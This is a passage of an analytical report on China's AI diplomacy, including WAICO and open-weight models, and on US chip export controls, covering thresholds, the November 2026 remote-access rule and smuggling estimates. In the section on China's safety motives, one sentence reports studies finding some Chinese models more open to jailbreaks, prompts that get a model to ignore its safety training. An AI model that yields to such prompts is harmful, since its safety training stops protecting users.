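Much of that earlier work goes through the Belt and Road Initiative and regional groups. China has an AI innovation plan for Belt and Road countries and a three-year programme on AI, human resources and scientific training for members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Li Xiuquan, a director at the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, described both at an open-science conference in Shanghai, according to allAfrica. He also said that about 30,000 datasets were publicly available to AI institutions and government agencies. He seems not to have said how many people the programmes had trained, or how much foreigners used the data. Without such numbers, it is hard to tell whether the programmes do more than hold meetings.

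Besides the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN, the regional centres that Xi promised would bring in the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security bloc, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference High Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*.

The SCO has gone furthest in adopting China's agenda. Its leaders issued a declaration on deeper AI cooperation, and Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces the text. The declaration names nine countries, all of which have signed the WAICO agreement. India, also an SCO member, is not among the nine.

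BRICS has been less enthusiastic about WAICO. Seven of its 11 members have signed up, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Sytnik noticed that the BRICS leaders' declaration in Delhi in September 2026 welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but left out WAICO, which China had launched there. The omission may be entirely because India was the host. China takes over the chair in 2027 and could raise the matter again.

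The China AI Safety and Development Association gives foreign safety researchers somebody in China to talk to. Chinese institutions presented it during the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other governments run. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It does not regulate Chinese companies; the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies still do that.

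### Open-weight models as diplomacy

Open-weight models have probably done more to spread Chinese AI abroad than any of these bodies. A ministry in Nairobi can adapt a Chinese model to Swahili without a treaty or a licence from Beijing. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that China intends to make open-weight systems the world's default. American companies charge high prices for closed models, and she argues that cost and access matter more in poorer countries than a slightly higher benchmark score.

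Chinese analysts also see the political value. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that developers who build on a Chinese model may go on to adopt the software tools and cloud services that come with it, and that the United States has few means of limiting other countries' demand. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread this way too, more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

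The number of people who use the models is much less certain. García Herrero and Blablová both describe rapid adoption, but neither gives a figure. Nobody has a complete count, because users don't have to report back after downloading a model. A single download may serve a million customers or sit on a student's laptop. Download totals are therefore a better measure of interest than of use.

The strategy also has a cost for China, because a company can't charge much for a model that anyone can run. García Herrero describes an industry with world-class engineering and almost no visible profit, in which competitors keep cutting one another's margins. Beijing gains influence from free models, but the companies fund them and may not be able to do so for long. If a company started charging for its best model, or a government restricted downloads, China's offer would lose its most attractive part.

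### Members, critics and the Chinese reply

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, gave the warmest endorsement from a member government. At the Shanghai conference he said that he appreciated China's leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading international institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But a guest at the launch would be expected to praise it, and the report comes from the host's news agency. Kazakhstan's actions are more informative. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI and its supply chains, and in July it became a founder of WAICO. The agreement allows a country to belong to both.

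Russia treats WAICO as one channel among several. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called AI an additional area of cooperation with China, Vesti reported. Russia also promotes its own approach to AI through the UN, BRICS and the SCO, according to Klerk.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, said that AI cannot be left to a handful of countries or companies and that "every nation needs a seat at the table." That argument probably carries the most weight with small countries. A government such as Lesotho's or Togo's has no part in American or Chinese decisions about frontier models, but it has a vote in WAICO, even if only on matters such as training courses.

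Some Western critics think WAICO is mostly for show, an attitude that The Business Times considers common in the West. Others worry that it will be effective. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, argues in the CEIAS collection that China wants to normalise state control of information in AI governance. WAICO can help do this without replacing any existing forum, by training officials and setting standards. Its members can then argue for the Chinese approach in more influential forums. Caster considers China's bid for leadership more aspiration than achievement so far, but calls Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe.

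Chinese officials answer that WAICO is open to all. Guo repeated in November that China hoped more countries would join, and the agreement's only condition for membership is the Council's approval. Chinese commentators go further. Xu (2025), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, presented the proposal as a response to "deepening fractures across the global technology landscape". Asia Times reported that Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, accused Washington of pushing global AI rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage, and said China wanted only a fairer say.

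WAICO's open membership is a fair reply to critics who call it an exclusive bloc, but it doesn't address Caster's complaint, which is about what the organisation will teach. The first training courses and draft standards should partly settle whether he is right. His fear will look exaggerated if a course for African regulators covers how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it will have been justified if the course covers how to filter political content.

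### Does concern about AI risk explain China's conduct?

China may have several motives at once, and different officials may have different ones. The sensible test is to compare what each motive would lead China to do with what China has done.

Chinese officials say they worry about AI's dangers. Li Xiuquan told the Shanghai conference that "security and development must advance in tandem", and Xi has spoken of loss of control over AI. If this worry were the main reason for China's diplomacy, one would expect strict rules at home, organisations with the expertise to test models, and a readiness to accept limits that hurt its own interests.

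Li listed China's domestic rules: principles for responsible AI, ethical guidelines and interim regulations on generative AI. The regulations took effect in August 2023, well before most countries had anything similar, and they put real duties on companies. They also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so they protect the Communist Party as well as the public. Because they apply to services offered to the public inside China, they largely don't cover a company that builds a powerful model without offering it to the Chinese public, or publishes one for foreigners to download.

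The evidence for this motive is weaker abroad. WAICO has no scientific body and no power to test anything, and it excludes military AI. China signed the statements of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Paris in 2025, but in September 2024 it declined to endorse a non-binding blueprint on military AI that about 60 countries supported in Seoul. According to studies that Blablová cites, some leading Chinese models are also more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. She thinks WAICO could do some good if it led Chinese developers to test their models more thoroughly.

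WAICO's design shows that China was not trying to create an organisation to control frontier AI. Its leaders may still be sincere about risk but prefer to deal with the most serious dangers in talks with Washington, since the other leading developers are American.

### Markets and technology

García Herrero is the clearest advocate of the commercial explanation, and Blablová lists new channels for selling Chinese AI among WAICO's likely benefits. If this explanation is right, we would expect China's organisations to help Chinese companies find customers.

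The organisations do seem designed to help sell Chinese technology. One of WAICO's stated functions is to match supply with demand, and the supplier among its members will usually be Chinese. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that the conference where China launched WAICO produced a record 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before. But those purchases may not become contracts, and the conference is a trade fair that would have drawn buyers without the launch.

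The free models bring in little money themselves, but they may help companies win customers for paid services. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, expects the winners in AI to be the companies that install systems in factories, connect the data, retrain the workers and collect annual fees, Asia Times reported.

The commercial explanation accounts for a good deal of what China is selling, but for very little of the foreign technology it needs to buy. China lacks advanced chips and the machines to make them, and no other WAICO member can supply either. The nearest thing on offer is computing power in Southeast Asia, but Chinese companies were already training models there before WAICO existed. China also held back when the United States offered to sell it chips. By late May 2026, American officials had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies,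 but Nvidia had delivered none, which Fudan University attributed partly to Beijing's caution.

### Weakening support for US export controls

Xi's July complaint about "overstretching" national security was aimed at European chip restrictions as well as American ones, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Chen says the easing of export controls is one of the things China truly cares about in its talks with Washington. China's organisations may well serve the same end, by building support for the view that the controls are unfair.

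If that were their main purpose, China would have concentrated on the countries whose help the controls depend on, such as the Netherlands and South Korea. Neither has joined WAICO, and China would not accept Taiwan as a member state. Kenya and Cuba may well agree with Beijing about the controls, but they have no part in enforcing them.

The pressure might work less directly. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries which join a competing Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. Although it is only a draft, American officials would have no reason to write it if they thought WAICO was harmless. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, would be the first test of the warning. Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica and has been invited to join WAICO, has an obvious reason to wait. If the United States forced such countries to choose, some might resent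 it, and China's complaint about exclusive blocs would gain force.

For now, this looks like a side benefit for Beijing. China has talked of a shared future in technology since 2015, seven years before the first broad chip controls, and the controls have only tightened since WAICO's launch.

### A coalition of developing countries

Xi called WAICO an answer to "the call of the Global South". Several outside observers agree that it is meant for the Global South, but see more self-interest in China's reasons. Magliveras thinks its promoters care little about Western states and are looking to Asia, Africa and possibly Latin America, which have many votes in the UN General Assembly. Blablová expects it to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN.

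A government that wanted such a group would make joining easy, ask little of members and care more about their number than their technical ability. WAICO fits this description closely. Any state may apply, the organisation can start with three ratifications, members can leave with a year's notice, and the agreement does not limit any country's AI programme. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members and 13 African countries have signed. China has also backed the organisation with the training, cheap models and vote that poorer countries ask for. American policy has helped too, and Blablová mentions Washington's short-lived requirement for export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models as one reason why China might seem the steadier partner.

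The coalition is loose, however. Several of the countries China most wants have not joined. India's absence matters most, because India also wants to speak for the Global South and held its own AI summit in 2026. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO proved to be truly multilateral and gave its members real influence over decisions. The countries that have joined are keeping their other options open, as Kazakhstan has, and they have not yet had to do anything for China. A stronger test will come when the UN votes on an AI question that divides Beijing and Washington, and the 38 signatories have to choose between them.

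## How US chip controls work

The "technology barriers" that Chinese officials want other governments to remove are mainly American licence requirements for advanced chips. A company must get approval from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it ships these chips, and BIS decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case. Under "case-by-case" review, it starts with no presumption either way. BIS can tighten or loosen the controls considerably by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

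### Chip, buyer, use and applicant

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the companies that will own or use it, and the purpose. The restricted destinations are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. That group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

The control also applies to Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023, a supplier has needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country, wherever the chips will be located (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). ByteDance, for example, cannot avoid the requirement by buying servers through a subsidiary in Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that the requirement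 had not lapsed when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, perhaps because some exporters thought it had.

The supplier applies for the licence, not the Chinese buyer. The supplier may be Nvidia, a distributor in Singapore that re-exports the chips, or a firm that transfers servers to another firm in the same country. BIS also claims authority over many chips made abroad if their production depended on American software or equipment, as nearly all advanced production does. A Taiwanese factory can therefore need a US licence to ship chips to Shenzhen.

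BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, and selling to them usually requires a licence even for less advanced goods. Enforcement can be slow. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines through its Korean subsidiary to a listed Chinese company in 2021 and 2022, according to BIS.

### The thresholds and the chips designed to fit under them

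BIS decides which chips to control mainly by how fast they do arithmetic. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by the bit length lets BIS compare chips that work at different levels of precision.

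Under the October 2022 rules, BIS controlled a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia made versions of its A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, which exempted them from the controls, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 still did arithmetic as fast as the H100. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base for the model that set off the fall in technology shares in early 2025.

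In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could have split one powerful processor into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and wired them together. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the strictest controls apply to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Sellers could ship some chips in this lower band, known as the "grey zone", after notifying BIS. BIS also expanded the licence requirement to cover 43 countries, to stop goods reaching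 China through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Controlled | Controlled |
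| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Not controlled |

Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just outside both parts of the lower band. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density is under 3.2. It does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20's memory is larger and faster than the original H100's. The H20 is therefore weak for training models but rather good for running them. In December 2024 BIS began to control fast memory too, which limited the memory Chinese chip designers could buy for their own processors.

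### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration tried to manage where advanced chips went worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 close allies and partners that could buy freely. China and the other restricted countries remained largely shut out. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that every other country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, got a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. That is equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips. A country could double its quota by aligning its own controls with American ones.

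The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but kept the older China controls. It also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips might break US law, and that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

US policy on direct sales to China changed faster. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip there, which stopped sales. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In July Washington reversed the ban, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Beijing then restricted H20 imports.

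In December 2025 Trump offered China a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's, with more memory. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The seller must show that the exports will not reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the volume of any product that a seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it sells in the United States.

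Trump said the government would take 25% of the sales. The administration set this up as an import tariff, which applies when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States to China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres anywhere else, according to the Federal Register (2026). ByteDance therefore had a better chance of getting an H200 for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur. BIS may have drawn this distinction because chips in China cannot be counted again as foreign capacity, or it may have wanted sales to pass through American testing.

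The licensed chips were still not reaching China in September 2026, long after American officials had approved about ten buyers. By then the main obstacle was on the Chinese side. The Hindustan Times reported in December that Beijing has in effect blocked H200 imports to push companies towards domestic chips. Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them in if the chip shortage became severe.

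### Renting, and the Megaspeed case

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could get access to better chips more easily by renting them. A developer in Hangzhou could send its data to a server in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result, while the chips never entered China. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the US government may have left this route open because it let officials see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and left something to restrict later.

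Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to separate renting from smuggling. It used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. That business was generally legal, but some of the chips are suspected of having gone on to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports used by Epoch AI.

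The missing 50,000 chips could be in storage or in transit, so they are not proof of smuggling. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. Published figures for Megaspeed's dealings with Nvidia range from $4.6 billion to $12 billion, partly because some cover imports up to a given date and others cover deals.

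The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a businesswoman whom US authorities believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China rejects that account, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. TechSpot identified the woman as Alice Huang, a former senior executive at Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Bessent said his department and others had pressed for months for action on Megaspeed, and Commerce had obstructed it. BIS released its rule on renting within days of the resignation.

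### The rule of 16 November 2026

The new rule applies to anyone who supplies advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from the restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS calculates aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of all the chips involved. The rule applies in every country outside the United States, so a centre in Norway with a large Chinese customer is covered.

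The limit is low for a developer training a frontier model, who needs many thousands of chips. It allows about 760 H100s (12,000,000 divided by the H100's TPP of 15,800), which press reports usually round to 750. VOA's figure of about 330 is for a newer generation of Nvidia chips, each with a TPP of around 36,000. By comparison, a reported lease to Tencent that Oracle cancelled in early November was for 100,000 chips, according to ChinaTalk.

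An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres", which share work over a network, as one. BIS also considers whom the immediate customer is working for. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a Singaporean firm rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, that counts as access for the Chinese company.

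Suppliers must therefore find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. This moves much of the policing from BIS, a small government agency, to Nvidia, server makers and their lawyers.

The rule covers chips already installed abroad. An operator that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs BIS's permission, even though no hardware moves, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that BIS, in guidance of 1 December, gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and promised to review applications case by case.

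BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of how the chips will be used. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies with American headquarters or parents can still receive chips there without a licence if the supplier reports the shipments every month. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for a group of approved organisations.

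New rules also require factories and packaging companies to get a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless BIS recognises the designer as "approved" or "authorized". ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reported that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause some shipments to Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Baidu.

Renting is exempt if the Chinese company uses the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks the next video on TikTok, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so an inspector cannot tell from the hardware which one the customer is running. DayOne, which runs two of the largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance.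 If BIS too readily accepted the customer's description of how it uses the chips, Chinese companies could keep renting a large share of the chips they rent now.

The other gap is data centres inside the United States. The rule as written does not cover a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Chip sales to a data centre there are not exports, so BIS has few powers over what happens in it.

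BIS may also lack the power to enforce parts of the rule abroad. It had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it never became law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether existing law supports the whole rule. Data centre operators that lose Chinese customers have a reason to challenge the rule in court.

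Political support is also uncertain. BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". Commerce still has to enforce the rule. A week after it came out, ChinaTalk reported that Trump had pressed Nvidia's board into reinstating Huang, who has long lobbied for looser controls.

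### How much computing power gets past the controls

Estimates of chip smuggling depend heavily on assumptions because smugglers don't report their sales. Epoch AI made two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, and got about 280,000 "H100-equivalents", meaning the computing power of that many H100s. Half of this came from one case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which raised the estimate to about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers on the Chinese black market by their likely sales, and got about 700,000.

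Combining the two, Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling investigators detect, which Epoch put at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two other estimates are of similar size, but the three are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch took its method for estimating black-market sales from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates could be wrong. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling significantly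 undermines the controls, and the documented cases are large enough to support that conclusion without the estimates.

Renting is easier to observe, because large data centres are visible and their operators have investors. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply about a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, based on a count of domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. That would be about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Before the new rule, the institute expected remote access to reach 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027. It expected smuggling to fall to 7% of the supply by the end of that year, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

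ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a fifth, down from its April estimate of more than a third, so none of these shares is precise. It thinks rented chips matter more than their share suggests, because they sit in large clusters suited to training. Its estimate rises to a third when it counts only computing power that could train the most advanced models. Almost all the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, which should make the rule easier to enforce at first, but middlemen might later lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

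China's own output is small by comparison. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that Huawei's AI chips would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, even on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei made 2 million of them. It projected a fall to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improved. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States that year. These sources favour strict controls, so they are likely to stress Huawei's weakness, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is similar, at under 4% of Nvidia's output.

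### The case that controls preserve a lead

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the part of AI where China is furthest behind and would find it hardest to catch up. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The Institute for Progress calculated that, with no exports or smuggling, the American advantage in chips made in 2026 would be 21 to 49 times. It also expects any American chips sold to China to add to the Chinese supply rather than replace domestic chips, because Chinese factories cannot meet demand and Beijing will reserve part of the market for them anyway. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is consistent with the prediction that it will reserve part of the market.

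Chinese models are only six or seven months behind, which is surprising if chips matter so much. The gap may also have narrowed. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

One explanation for the steady gap is that the controls have never been tight. Smuggled and rented chips make up a large part of China's supply, and distillation and copying let Chinese developers save computing power that American companies had to use. The steady gap is therefore weak evidence about what strict controls would do. Chips also don't explain the whole gap. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese start-ups also lacked capital.

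ChinaTalk estimated how far the November rule would set back China's supply of computing power by comparing how much Chinese companies would have in large clusters with and without the rule. For every 10 percentage points of rented capacity that BIS actually stops, China's supply would fall a bit more than one month further behind by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk's headline figure is a six-month delay, which at that rate would require BIS to stop somewhat more than half of the rented capacity. ChinaTalk expects a smaller effect on the quality of AI models.

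Chinese companies are already warning of delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Zhipu (Z.ai) may not release its GLM-5.5 model until 2027, according to an unnamed source quoted by Reuters. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. These warnings came within weeks of the rule, before the deadline for existing customers, so they are mostly forecasts.

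American AI companies have a commercial interest in this argument, because the controls hold back their competitors. Anthropic argues for tighter controls in two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI systems to exist. It also thinks a secure American lead would make it easier to engage China on safety. If the most important systems do arrive that soon, a six-month delay could matter a great deal, even if China later makes all its own chips.

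### The case that controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Opponents argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won on quality. Before 2022 most Chinese AI companies could buy Nvidia's chips and had little reason to put up with Huawei's hardware and unfamiliar software. Huawei had about a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, roughly double its share two years earlier, and the bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Investors seem to agree. The day after BIS released the November rule, shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia would profit from the sales, has similarly argued that American companies can hold off Chinese rivals better by competing with them.

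These market shares show who supplies China's chips, but not how much computing power China has. If foreign chips disappear from the market, domestic companies' share can rise to 90% even if they make no more chips than before. The controls would backfire only if they sped up Chinese chip production by enough to make up for the chips China lost.

US restrictions on chips push Chinese customers towards Huawei, but restrictions on chipmaking machines keep SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, from producing the most advanced designs. CXMT's trouble making fast memory also limits Huawei. An American government could relax the controls on chips and keep those on machines, which would take customers from Huawei without helping it make better products. But Beijing has been turning away American chips, so more generous licences might not win many of those customers back.

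Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* said the November rule would disrupt supply chains but not stop China's steady progress in AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, gives this view some support. It argues that Chinese factories can run efficient open models on modest hardware and collect industrial data that others lack. Controls on training chips would not prevent that. But this argument is about AI in manufacturing, and it doesn't show whether China can train a frontier model without Nvidia.

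Chan and Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the answer depends on domestic hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia machines abroad. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether the Huawei systems can sustain long training runs. Huawei says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be available in the first quarter, nine months earlier than planned. The existing rental contracts will need American licences around the same time.

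## How the chip dispute enters the talks

Chinese AI companies need American chips, and American manufacturers need Chinese minerals, so each government can hurt the other by refusing export licences. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the trade negotiations and the talks on AI, so a dispute about chips can easily spread from one to the other.

### The minerals China can withhold

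China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the leading producer of germanium.

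The Chinese controls work much like the American ones. An exporter must get a licence from the Ministry of Commerce, which can refuse or delay the licence, or ask who the final user is. China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and later added antimony and some graphite products, according to Diario Libre's *China suspende hasta enero los controles a la exportación de minerales estratégicos* (2026). In December 2024, after the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban caused shortages, and some American companies rerouted shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025).

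In April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In October it added five more and claimed authority over some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does over foreign-made chips.

Under the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan later that month, both sides reduced tariffs, and China suspended the October controls and the ban on the three metals for about a year. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. On 9 November China announced a two-month extension of the rare-earth suspension, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the metals ban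 from 27 November to 27 January.

| Chinese control | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences introduced from 2023 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and some graphite products, to any country | In force |
| December 2024 order, first clause | Dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) for the US military | In force |
| December 2024 order, second clause | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
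| April 2025 licences | Seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 controls | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery materials and some foreign-made products | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

China has thus kept most of its means of pressure. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, described the November extension as a pause in restrictions aimed at the United States, not the end of China's control system. The licences also allow Beijing to slow deliveries without openly breaking the truce. American officials have repeatedly complained that rare-earth magnets arrive more slowly and in smaller quantities than they expected, and Bessent raised this with He in a video call in early November, The Business Times reported. Outsiders can't easily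 tell whether slow licensing is deliberate.

The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals, but this will take time. In July Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop granting most waivers for them from 1 January 2027. The Russian news agency Interfax, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon has since told contractors it will still make exceptions. The contractors had warned that without Chinese material they could not supply missiles, munitions and engines needed for the conflict with Iran.

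### What China did after the November chip rule

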